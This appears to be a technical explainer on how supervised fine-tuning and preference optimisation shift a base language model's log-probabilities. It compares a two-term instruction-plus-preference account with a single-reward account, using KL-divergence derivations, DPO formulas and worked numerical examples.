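# Splitting the effect of fine-tuning into an instruction term and a preference term

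## Base models, fine-tuning stages and likelihoods

A language model assigns probabilities to text and writes by drawing words from those probabilities. Developers of chat assistants usually make one in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of general text produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model on example answers to instructions. Finally, preference optimisation trains the model towards answers that people, or a model standing in for them, rate higher. The result is the aligned model.

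The RLHF Book, a textbook on these methods, gives an example of the difference fine-tuning makes. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without fine-tuning, completes the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then produces unrelated text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, names Bush in a full sentence and stops after adding his dates in office.

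With both the base model and the aligned model, one can measure how much fine-tuning has changed the probability of a given text, but it is harder to say what that change consists of. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Imprint* that it is the sum of two terms and a constant. One term comes from SFT and scores how well the text follows instructions and format, and the other comes from preference optimisation and scores how well the text satisfies human preferences. Other researchers find a single kind of score in both stages, and there is a case for doubting that the change divides cleanly into parts at all.

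### How a model scores a text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these. For a prompt x and an answer y with T tokens,

π(y | x) = π(token 1 | x) × π(token 2 | x, token 1) × … × π(token T | x, all earlier tokens)

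where π stands for the model. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in turn. The answer as a whole then has probability 0.01.

These products shrink very fast. A 200-token answer in which each token has probability 0.3 has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁵. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The three-token answer has a natural log-probability of −0.693 − 1.609 − 2.303 = −4.605, and the 200-token answer has one of about −241. Logarithms also turn ratios into differences, so if one model's log-probability for a text is 2.3 higher than another's, the text is about ten times as probable under the first model.

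A sum over tokens grows with the length of the text. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) instead takes the average over the tokens of the answer. Wu and colleagues define their quantity as a sum over a whole text, with no separate prompt. The formulas below keep the prompt fixed and sum over the answer.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT data consists of prompts paired with good answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models' expressed opinions change during training, used two popular but quite different datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic tasks and answers.

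Training lowers the following loss:

SFT loss = − average over the pairs of log π(y | x)

Lowering the SFT loss means raising the log-probability of the example answers. Because that log-probability is a sum over tokens, SFT amounts to the same next-token prediction as pretraining, on a much narrower range of data. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as imitation of an expert. Every example is an answer to copy, and none is marked as bad. Other answers lose probability only because the probabilities must sum to one.

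The base model matters as the starting point of training, but it does not appear in this formula, and the loss does not penalize moving away from it.

### Preference optimisation with a reward model

Preference optimisation starts from the SFT model and uses comparisons between answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. These comparisons are often easier to collect than expert answers.

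The labeller need not be human. According to Lambert's chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* in the RLHF Book, most of the popular datasets for direct methods are now synthetic, with a strong model rating answers that other models wrote. For two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers instead labelled answers by which model wrote them, taking the chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion.

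To turn comparisons into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of answer A beating answer B is

P(A beats B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the better answer 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. Comparisons can never reveal that number.

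The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that puts out a single score. Developers fit it by minimising

reward-model loss = − average over the comparisons of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its own answers earn high rewards. The objective also contains a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the SFT model:

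maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ πref), with answers y drawn from π

β sets how strongly the penalty pulls the model back towards the reference. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the language model could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

### KL divergence and its direction

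The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q,

KL(P ‖ Q) = the average of log P(y) − log Q(y), with y drawn from P

It is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally gives a different number, because the average is then taken over outcomes from the other distribution. A prompt with only two possible answers, A and B, can show this difference.

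| Reference model (A, B) | Tuned model (A, B) | KL(tuned ‖ reference) | KL(reference ‖ tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 99%, 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 50%, 50% | 99.9999%, 0.0001% | 0.69 | 6.21 |
| 99%, 1% | 50%, 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

When the tuned model comes first in the divergence, as in preference optimisation, lowering the probability of answer B raises the divergence to at most log 2, or about 0.69. When the reference model comes first, the divergence grows without limit as the tuned probability of B goes to zero, because half of the reference model's draws are B. The bottom row shows the reverse case, in which the tuned model raises the probability of an answer that is rare under the reference model. There the tuned-first divergence is larger, and it grows without limit as the reference probability of B goes to zero.

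So the penalty strongly discourages text that is implausible under the reference model, but discourages a loss of variety less strongly. If the model drops half of what the reference model would write, the penalty is at most 0.69β. If it collapses completely and puts all the probability on the 200-token answer from earlier, the penalty would be about 241β, assuming that answer had probability 10⁻¹⁰⁵ under the reference model.

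*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows the same trade-off by writing the divergence as cross-entropy minus entropy. The cross-entropy is high when the tuned model writes text that is improbable under the reference, and the entropy is high when the tuned model's answers are varied. In the top row of the table, the cross-entropy is 0.69 and the entropy is 0.06.

The SFT loss also involves a KL divergence, but with the arguments reversed. The average loss equals KL(data ‖ model) plus a quantity that depends only on the data, so minimising the loss minimises that divergence. An example answer adds a lot to the loss if the model gives it almost no probability. SFT therefore pushes the model to spread probability over all the example answers, while the preference stage leaves it freer to concentrate on fewer answers.

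### Preference optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same comparisons and aims at the same KL-penalised objective, but trains no separate reward model and does no reinforcement learning. It relies on the fact that the objective has an exact solution on paper. At that solution, the reward of an answer equals

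β × [log π(y | x) − log πref(y | x)] + a number that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the unknown number cancels. What remains contains only log-probabilities, which any developer can compute:

DPO loss = − average over the comparisons of log σ(β × [gain of the chosen answer − gain of the rejected answer])

Here the gain of an answer is its log-probability under the model being trained minus its log-probability under the reference model. Multiplying the gain by β gives the implicit reward, which is the reward for which the current model would already be optimal.

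At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, all gains are zero, and the implied chance that the chosen answer is preferred is 50%. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of a chosen answer by 6 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 4, the margin is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the implied chance rises to 73%. Each update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

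The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less likely. Lambert lists this likelihood displacement among the core issues with DPO, and Chen, Chen and Yin were still proposing a remedy in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026).

DPO also differs from reinforcement learning in the text it learns from. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model generates during training, while DPO in its basic form trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, which may come from other models. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference when they have it, and otherwise make a substitute by first training on the chosen answers alone.

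### The likelihood shift

Write π0 for the base model, π1 for the SFT model and π2 for the aligned model. The likelihood shift of an answer is

Δ(x, y) = log π2(y | x) − log π0(y | x)

A positive shift means that fine-tuning as a whole made the answer more probable. Wu and colleagues call the same difference the Raw Alignment Imprint and use it to detect AI-written text. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also detects AI-written text, using an implicit reward derived from a base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart.

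The average of the shift Δ over answers sampled from the aligned model is exactly KL(π2 ‖ π0), which cannot be negative. Over answers sampled from the base model, the average is −KL(π0 ‖ π2), which cannot be positive. For text from any other source, such as a human author, the average can be positive or negative.

A large shift does not mean that the aligned model will ever write the text. If an answer starts at a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁵ and becomes a million times more probable, its shift is nearly 14, but it will still never appear. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* also distinguishes its likelihood measure from the behaviour of a model that writes freely, and tests the two separately.

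Adding and subtracting log π1 splits the shift by stage:

Δ = (log π2 − log π1) + (log π1 − log π0)

If an answer has log-probability −60 under the base model, −42 under the SFT model and −45 under the aligned model, its shift is 15, made up of +18 from SFT and −3 from preference optimisation. The two terms would still sum to 15 with any other model in the middle. For example, if an unrelated model gave the same answer a log-probability of −300, the terms would be −240 and +255. A longer training process only adds more terms. The RLHF Book lists reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers as a third kind of fine-tuning in current practice, and a model from that stage would add another difference to the sum.

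The equation holds by arithmetic for any three models, so it is not evidence for a theory of fine-tuning. The dispute is over how to interpret the two bracketed terms.

Wu and colleagues treat each stage as a constrained optimisation problem and set aside the details of training. On their two-term account, log π1 − log π0 is a hidden score for following instructions and format, and log π2 − log π1 is the reward divided by β, each up to a constant. Wang and colleagues defend a single-reward account, in which SFT already learns an implicit reward like the one DPO learns, so the two differences are the same kind of quantity, learned from different data. On the training-dynamics account, each difference is the accumulated result of many small gradient steps. A step on one answer also changes the probabilities of others, so neither difference has to match the solution of any optimisation problem.

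## The two-term account: an instruction term plus a preference term

Developers select the example answers used for SFT, and Wu and colleagues suppose that a hidden quality score V, for following instructions and format, governs the selection. They assume only that V exists, so nobody has to write it down or measure it. They then derive which model would meet a given standard of quality while otherwise staying as close as possible to the base model.

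### Supervised fine-tuning as a constrained problem

Let P be any candidate for the SFT model. The first problem is

minimise KL(P ‖ π0), subject to: the average of V(y), with y drawn from P, is at least μ

where μ is the required quality. Keeping the divergence small is meant to preserve the base model's command of language and its knowledge. The approach follows the principle of maximum entropy, by which one chooses, among all the distributions that satisfy a requirement, the one that assumes the least beyond it.

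Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: another question, a plain answer and a well-organised answer. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Quality is 0 for the question and 1 for either answer, so the base model's average quality is 0.30, and the developers want 0.90. Many distributions meet that standard. One puts 10% on the question and 90% on the well-organised answer, and its divergence from the base model is 1.78. Another puts 10% on the question, 60% on the plain answer and 30% on the well-organised answer. Its divergence is 0.79, the lowest of any distribution that meets the standard.

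The general solution comes from the method of Lagrange multipliers, which adds each constraint to the quantity being minimised, with a multiplier in front:

L = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / π0(y)] + γ (Σ P(y) − 1) − λ (Σ P(y) V(y) − μ)

The sums run over all possible responses. The multiplier γ makes the probabilities add up to one, and λ enforces the quality standard. At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each P(y) is zero:

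log P(y) + 1 − log π0(y) − λV(y) + γ = 0

Solving for P(y) gives

P(y) = π0(y) × exp(λV(y)) × exp(−(1 + γ))

The last factor is the same for every response, so it only rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It therefore equals 1/Z1, where Z1 = Σ π0(y) exp(λV(y)). Multiplying each probability by the exponential of a score and then rescaling is called an exponential tilt.

λ depends on how demanding the standard is. If the base model already meets it, λ is zero and nothing changes. In the example, λ is ln 21, or about 3.04. The tilt multiplies the probability of each answer by 21 and leaves the probability of the question unchanged, which gives 0.70, 4.20 and 2.10. Dividing these by their sum, 7, gives 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30.

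Because V is hidden, its units are arbitrary, and Wu and colleagues absorb λ into it. From here on V stands for the old V multiplied by λ, so in the example V is (0, ln 21, ln 21), and the SFT model is

π1(y) = π0(y) exp(V(y)) / Z1

The step is algebraically harmless, but it makes V depend on how strict the standard was as well as how good the text is. The same answer would have a higher V if the developers had asked for an average quality of 0.95.

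The tilt can also be pictured as a filter. Suppose a curator collects responses written by the base model and keeps every answer, but only one in 21 of the responses that are just another question. The collection will then contain the three kinds in proportions of 10%, 60% and 30%, exactly as in π1. The base model did not write most actual SFT data, and it is disputed whether training on that data solves this constrained problem at all.

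### Preference optimisation as a constrained problem

For the second stage there is no need to invent a problem, because developers already use one. It is the KL-penalised objective, with the SFT model as the reference model:

maximise the average of R(y), with y drawn from P, minus β × KL(P ‖ π1)

Only one constraint remains, that the probabilities add up to one. Giving it a multiplier γ and setting the derivative to zero as before leads to

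R(y) − β (log P(y) + 1) + β log π1(y) − γ = 0

After division by β and some rearranging, this becomes log P(y) = log π1(y) + R(y)/β − log Z2, or

π2(y) = π1(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z2, with Z2 = Σ π1(y) exp(R(y)/β)

This is an exponential tilt again, now of the SFT model. To confirm that it really is the maximum, one can rewrite the objective. For any P,

average of R − β × KL(P ‖ π1) = β log Z2 − β × KL(P ‖ π2)

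The first term on the right does not depend on P. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when P equals π2. So π2 is the unique best model, and any other model scores lower by β times its divergence from π2.

Suppose that labellers prefer the well-organised answer and are indifferent between the other two responses. Its reward R is 0.24, the others have a reward of zero, and β is 0.1. R/β for the well-organised answer is then 2.40, so the tilt multiplies its probability by e^2.40, or about 11. This turns (0.10, 0.60, 0.30) into (0.10, 0.60, 3.30). Dividing by the total, 4, gives the aligned model's probabilities of 0.025, 0.15 and 0.825.

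This is a large change for such a small difference in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.24 means that labellers choose the well-organised answer over the plain one only 56% of the time. The SFT model wrote the well-organised answer half as often as the plain one, while the aligned model writes it five and a half times as often, so the odds rose by a factor of 11. Most of that increase comes from β, since with β at 1 the same difference would have raised the odds by a factor of only 1.27.

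The first stage sets a minimum quality, while the second penalizes divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) solves a third version of the problem, which maximizes average reward subject to a limit on divergence from the reference model. The unique solution is again an exponential tilt, with a multiplier on the reward that depends on the divergence limit. That multiplier plays the same role as λ in the first stage and 1/β in the second. This is why Wu and colleagues can write both stages in one form, although the SFT problem is their own construction and the preference problem is a commonly used training objective.

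### Adding the two stages

Taking logarithms of the two solutions gives the change at each stage:

log π1(y) − log π0(y) = V(y) − log Z1

log π2(y) − log π1(y) = R(y)/β − log Z2

The left-hand sides add up to the likelihood shift, so

Δ(y) = V(y) + R(y)/β − C, with C = log Z1 + log Z2

This is the central result of the two-term account. V is the instruction term and R/β is the preference term. In the example, C is ln 7 + ln 4, or 3.33.

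| Response | π0 | V | π1 | R/β | π2 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another question | 0.70 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.025 | −3.33 |
| Plain answer | 0.20 | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.29 |
| Well-organised answer | 0.10 | 3.04 | 0.30 | 2.40 | 0.825 | 2.11 |

For the well-organised answer, 3.04 + 2.40 − 3.33 = 2.11, which is the logarithm of 0.825/0.10. The other rows work the same way.

The plain answer has a high instruction score and no penalty from the labellers, but it ends up less likely than it was under the base model. SFT tripled its probability, and preference optimisation then cut it to a quarter of that by shifting probability to the well-organised answer. The constant C explains the net loss. Its exponential is 28, the average of exp(V + R/β) over responses that the base model writes, and only a response above this average gains probability. The three responses have values of 1,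 21 and 231, so the plain answer, at 21, loses probability. A negative shift therefore shows only that a response fell below this average, not that it scored badly at either stage.

A tilt also leaves the odds between equally scored responses unchanged. The base model writes the plain answer twice as often as the well-organised one, and so does the SFT model, because the two answers have the same V. In the second stage, the question and the plain answer have the same reward, so their odds stay at one to six. On the two-term account, training can therefore change the relative frequency of two responses only if they differ in V or R.

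Wu and colleagues describe V as accounting for "style and format" and R for "value and preference". These labels are an interpretation, and the algebra would be the same without them. Good organisation, for instance, could reasonably count as format. It belongs to the preference term in the example only because the imagined developers did not select the SFT data for it and the imagined labellers rewarded it. If the developers had selected well-organised answers for the SFT data, part of the 2.40 would have been in V.

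### Why the constant depends on the prompt

Because Wu and colleagues leave out the prompt, C is for them one number that applies to every text. A chat model answers prompts, though, and each stage then has to rescale the probabilities of the responses to each prompt separately. Rafailov and colleagues accordingly write the normalising sum as Z(x), a function of the prompt. The full result for a prompt x is

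Δ(x, y) = V(x, y) + R(x, y)/β − C(x)

A second prompt is phrased so clearly that the base model already answers it nine times out of ten. The base model's probabilities for the same three kinds of response are now 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, while V and R/β are unchanged. The sum over responses is 0.10 + 0.60 × 21 + 0.30 × 231 = 82, up from 28, and C rises from 3.33 to 4.41. The well-organised answer has the same scores as before, but its shift falls from 2.11 to 1.04 because the base model was already doing much of what fine-tuning was meant to teach.

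Shifts are therefore directly comparable only between answers to the same prompt, where C(x) cancels out of the difference. The well-organised answer's shift is 2.40 higher than the plain one's under both prompts.

The zero points of V and R are arbitrary for a related reason. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt also leaves the optimal model unchanged, because the normalising sum grows to match. Giving the question a score of zero was therefore only a convention. Computing the preference term from the models as log π2 − log π1 gives (−1.39, −1.39, 1.01) in the example, where the table has (0, 0, 2.40). The two versions differ by ln 4 in every entry and describe the same preferences. Rafailov and colleagues show that the log-ratio is always the version of the reward whose normalising sum is one.

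### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

The formula for the second stage is older than the two-term account. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gave it an interpretation that also helps explain why the two terms are added. They wanted to explain why the KL penalty matters so much. Without it, the best possible model writes only the single highest-reward text. This collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the model explored well during training. Earlier work on translation, summarisation and code generation had found milder forms of it, in which text became less fluent and less varied.

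With the penalty, the best model is the result of a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. To derive this, Korbak and colleagues take β as 1 and assume that rewards are never positive, so that the exponential of a reward lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. It can be, for example, the probability that a text is inoffensive. Bayes' rule then gives

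P(text | inoffensive) = P(inoffensive | text) × P(text) / P(inoffensive)

The right-hand side is the tilt formula, with P(inoffensive) as the normalising constant. The ideal model writes what the reference model would write, given that the text is inoffensive.

Subtracting ln 11 from every R/β makes the highest value zero without changing any probability, so the preference stage of the example fits this scheme. The three responses then have chances of 1/11, 1/11 and 1 of being acceptable. Under the SFT model, the overall chance of an acceptable response is 0.10/11 + 0.60/11 + 0.30, or about 0.364. Given that a response is acceptable, the probability that it is the well-organised one is 0.30/0.364 = 0.825, as in the table.

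Korbak and colleagues also show that raising the KL-penalised objective brings the model closer to the posterior even when training cannot reach it exactly. Training usually cannot, because there may be no setting of the neural network's weights that reproduces the posterior. The objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the overall chance of an acceptable response, and the gap between the two is the model's divergence from the posterior. In the example, that logarithm is −1.01 and the SFT model's objective before this training is −1.68. Training can close the gap of 0.67 only by moving the model towards π2. Statisticians call this procedure variational inference.

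The two-term account amounts to two such updates in a row, with the posterior of the first as the prior of the second. The likelihoods of successive pieces of evidence multiply, so their logarithms add, which is why the account adds V and R/β. The order of the updates therefore should not matter. Applying the preference tilt to the base model first gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55, and the instruction tilt then gives 0.025, 0.15 and 0.825, the same as before. This requires V and R/β to be the same whichever stage comes first, but labellers usually compare answers that the SFT model wrote, so a different first stage could lead to a different reward.

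Korbak and colleagues do not extend the Bayesian reading to SFT, and their description of supervised training involves no prior. Wu and colleagues go further and use their constrained problem to treat SFT as an update on evidence about quality. Korbak and colleagues call their own proposal preliminary and note that they had not yet used it to explain why, in earlier experiments, average reward grew roughly as the square root of the divergence during training.

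### From a log-ratio to a composite reward

The tilt formula also predates Rafailov and colleagues, who credit earlier work for it. It had been hard to use because its normalising sum runs over every possible response, and even estimating that sum takes a lot of computation. In DPO, they rearranged the formula to get the reward from the log-ratio of the two models. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, this loses no generality, because every reward that the Bradley-Terry model can express has an equivalent of the form β × log(π/πref).

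*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) extended this from preference optimisation to fine-tuning of any kind. It proposes that every fine-tuned model is the solution to a KL-constrained reward problem relative to its pretrained model. To prove this, the paper defines the reward as β times the log-ratio of the fine-tuned model to the pretrained one. Substituting this reward into the tilt formula gives the fine-tuned model as the optimum. The proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so it also covers SFT.

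From this Zhu and colleagues define a composite reward with two components. One takes the base model to the SFT model, and the other takes the SFT model to the aligned model. They join the two with the sign ∘, which mathematicians use for applying one function after another, and do not spell out the operation. With exponential tilts it has to be addition, because multiplying the two tilts gives

π2(y) = π0(y) exp(V(y) + R(y)/β) / (Z1 × Z2)

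A single round of training from the base model, with V + R/β as the reward in units of β, would have the same optimum as the two stages. Zhu and colleagues conclude that, with the right reward, developers could train a base model directly into an aligned one.

Zhu and colleagues used a small model's likelihood shift as the training signal for a larger model in two settings. The first was a summarisation task that rewarded summaries with a length between 20 and 30. They took the shift from base Qwen2-1.5B to its aligned version and trained base Qwen2-7B to reproduce it. The resulting model performed comparably to a 7B model that had gone through SFT and reinforcement learning separately.

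In the second setting, general chat, Zhu and colleagues used the shift from the small base model to its released instruction-tuned version. Applying this shift to the base version of a stronger model raised its score only from 7.70 to 9.30 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts on which a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4. Transferring only the effect of a DPO stage, from the 1.5B instruction-tuned model to the 7B one, raised the score from 39.70 to 49.60. They attribute the weak first result to the knowledge that models acquire during SFT, which the small model's shift apparently did not carry over. The two experiments started from different models, so they do not cleanly compare the stages. They also do not directly test the sum, because the small model's shift could be exactly V + R/β and still work poorly on another model with different gaps in its knowledge.

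The proof has a more serious consequence for the two-term account, because if every fine-tuned model is optimal for some reward, then the claim that π1 is the tilt of π0 by some score V cannot be false. It would hold even for an SFT model trained on bad or random answers. The account is informative only if V and R have a meaning apart from the log-ratios, so that V tracks instruction-following and R is the reward that people's choices reveal. Zhu and colleagues claim no such meaning for their SFT component beyond its role in getting from one model to the next. Wu and colleagues do, and they also write the combination as a sum. They present their work as the first complete derivation for the whole pipeline of SFT and preference optimisation.

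### The case for the account

Wu and colleagues want to characterise what alignment does to the distribution of texts, so they set aside the details of training. Developers use many different algorithms, and none of them literally solves a Lagrangian, but on this view neither fact is an objection. The second half of the derivation covers both reinforcement learning and DPO, because they have the same objective.

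The Bayesian reading supports this approach. Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the attempt to reach it, and they distinguish failures of each kind. The reward may misrepresent what people want, or training may miss the optimum even when the reward is good. The two-term formula describes the target, so it isn't refuted if a trained model misses that target somewhat, but it would be useless if the model missed badly.

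Yang and colleagues give a reason to expect the preference stage to end close to the ideal tilt, even if it doesn't reach it exactly. If a model respects the limit on divergence from the reference model, and its average reward falls short of the best possible by ε, then its divergence from the ideal tilt is at most ε times the multiplier on the reward. With β at 0.1 the multiplier is 10, so a reward shortfall of 0.01 means a divergence of at most 0.1. The proof does not depend on the training method.

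Yang and colleagues' main application is best-of-N, which requires no training. It draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. In one of their examples, the reference model generates sequences of ten symbols, drawing each independently from three kinds with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With a divergence of 0.11 per symbol, the ideal tilt has probabilities of about 0.39, 0.16 and 0.45, and the average mix of symbols from best-of-3 was very close to that. They prove that best-of-N and the ideal tilt converge for long sequences if tokens are independent and rewards add up token by token, but acknowledge that neither assumption holds for real language models.

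Wu and colleagues apply the formula to text from any source, including human authors, but the divergence in this guarantee is an average over texts that the trained model itself writes. A text that the model would almost never produce contributes almost nothing to the average, so its likelihood shift could be far from V + R/β − C even if the bound holds.

The account is also attractive because it needs only log-probabilities. Anyone who can compute them under the base model and the aligned model can obtain V + R/β for any text, up to the constant. Wu and colleagues emphasise that this requires neither the reward model nor the training data. For their main experiments they used the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. The two models alone give only the sum, and splitting it into V and R/β requires further information or assumptions.

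The models must also be a matched pair, meaning that the aligned one descends from the base one. If one substitutes an unrelated base model π0′, the difference becomes

log π2(y) − log π0′(y) = V(y) + R(y)/β − C + [log π0(y) − log π0′(y)]

The term in brackets varies from text to text and reflects only how the two base models were pretrained. It does not cancel, even between two answers to the same prompt.

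The account is less well supported for SFT, where it has no counterpart to the guarantee from Yang and colleagues. Wu and colleagues concede that SFT is maximum-likelihood training and that real models may not reach the optimum. They argue that an SFT model will still concentrate its probability where the ideal one does, and conclude that its probabilities rise with V. But even at the exact optimum, it is the ratio π1/π0 that rises with V, and the probability itself also depends on the base model. If the base model in the example had put 99% on another question, the same instruction tilt would have left that response at 82.5%, making it the most likely of the three despite having the lowest score.

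## The single-reward account: supervised fine-tuning as reward learning

The two-term account has to assume a hidden quality score for SFT, because the SFT loss contains neither a reward nor a penalty for leaving the base model. Wang and colleagues start instead from the problem of imitating an expert. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which attempts to recover an unknown reward from an expert's behaviour, on the assumption that the expert acts optimally for that reward. From this they derive the ordinary SFT loss and conclude that SFT learns the same kind of implicit reward as DPO.

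### From imitation to the SFT loss

Let E be the distribution of the expert's answers to a prompt. Wang and colleagues begin with

minimise D(π ‖ E) + β × KL(π ‖ π0)

The first term measures how far the model is from the expert, and the second measures how far it has moved from the base model. Imitation learning traditionally uses an entropy bonus in place of the second term. Wang and colleagues replaced it because rewarding the model for spreading probability over the whole vocabulary could damage the base model's language ability.

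D is an f-divergence, which means that it has the form

D(π ‖ E) = Σ E(y) × f(π(y) / E(y))

for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Different choices of f give different divergences. With f(u) = ½|u − 1| the result is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

The next step uses the convex conjugate of f, written f*. For each number t, f*(t) is the largest value that ut − f(u) reaches as u varies. Convexity also allows the reverse: f(u) is the largest value of ut − f*(t) as t varies. Substituting this into the divergence gives every answer its own t. Wang and colleagues write it as −r(y) and read r as a reward. After exchanging the order of the minimum and the maximum, they have a search over rewards:

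maximise over r: −(average of f*(−r) over E) − (best value over π of: average of r over π − β × KL(π ‖ π0))

The last bracket is the preference-optimisation objective, with the base model as the reference. Its optimum is the exponential tilt π = π0 exp(r/β)/Z, where its value is β log Z.

For total variation, Wang and colleagues take f*(t) = t, so the first part is just the average reward of the expert's answers. The tilt formula also gives r = β(log π − log π0) + β log Z. When this replaces r, the two β log Z terms cancel and leave

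maximise over π: β × average over E of [log π(y | x) − log π0(y | x)]

This is β times the average increase in the example answers' log-probability from training. The base model's log-probabilities are fixed, so this quantity is highest where the SFT loss is lowest.

On this view, the model is optimal for some reward at every point in SFT. At the start, it equals the base model, and the reward is the same for every answer. SFT then moves the reward in a direction set by the example answers, while DPO moves it in a different direction, set by the difference between chosen and rejected answers. The proof in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* implied that any fine-tuned model is optimal for some reward, so the stronger part of the claim is that the SFT loss follows from a sensible imitation problem.

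### A bound on the reward

That part has a gap for total variation, where f*(t) = t holds only when t is between −½ and ½. Above ½ the conjugate is infinite, which rules out rewards below −½. Below −½ the conjugate stays at −½, so raising a reward above ½ brings no further benefit. The rewards of any two answers can therefore differ by at most 1, and their log-ratios log(π/π0) by at most 1/β, limits that SFT does not have.

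In the earlier example, the base model gave probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to another question, a plain answer and a well-organised answer. Suppose the expert's proportions are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. SFT run to its optimum reproduces these numbers. With β at 1, the solution to the total-variation problem is about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, much closer to the base model. The two agree once β is below about 0.27, because the permitted range of log-ratios is then wide enough. But if the expert never asks another question, SFT drives that response's log-ratio to minus infinity, which no positive β permits. This problem arises with real datasets because they leave out nearly every possible answer.

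In the appendix to their paper, Wang and colleagues restrict r to the permitted range in the general proof, but the step that yields the SFT loss uses f*(t) = t without a bound, and their list of conjugates gives no ranges. They define rewards for each token in its context, so the bound would apply to each token, but a single token's log-ratio is unbounded too. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, whose *f-GAN* (2016) Wang and colleagues cite for the conjugates, point out that values must stay within the permitted range and add a function to the end of their network to enforce this.

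One can repair the result by using the f whose conjugate really is f*(t) = t for all t. This f is zero at u = 1 and infinite everywhere else, so the divergence is zero if the model matches the expert exactly and infinite otherwise. The SFT loss therefore does follow from an imitation problem with a KL penalty, but that problem requires the model to copy the expert exactly. Only one distribution meets this requirement, so the penalty can't affect the solution.

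### The missing KL term

Wang and colleagues conclude, second, that ordinary SFT has lost the KL penalty. The term log π0 is still in the formula, but it is a constant. Whether an example answer has a log-probability of −20 or −200 under the base model, subtracting it doesn't change the gradient, so nothing in the loss keeps the model close to the base model.

They reasoned that smaller training steps might partly make up for this, so they lowered the SFT learning rate from the usual 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama 3 8B and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Mistral 7B. They started from the base versions of both models, with SFT on UltraChat-200K and preference optimisation on UltraFeedback, and left the settings of the preference stage unchanged.

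Wang and colleagues also tried two other divergences, Pearson χ² and squared Hellinger, whose training targets still depend on how far the model has moved from the base model. In the formulas below, u is the log-ratio of an example answer, and β and some value terms that they estimate from the model's raw output scores are omitted. Ordinary SFT maximises u, so the upward push on an example never weakens. The Pearson target is u − u²/4. Its push weakens as u grows, reaches zero at u = 2, when the answer is about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the base model, and reverses above that. The squared Hellinger target is u/(1 + u), and at u = 2 its push has a ninth of its initial strength.

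The table gives length-corrected win rates, in per cent, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent.

| Model and stage | SFT, usual rate | SFT, lower rate | Pearson χ² | Squared Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, after DPO | 17.3 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 19.6 |
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
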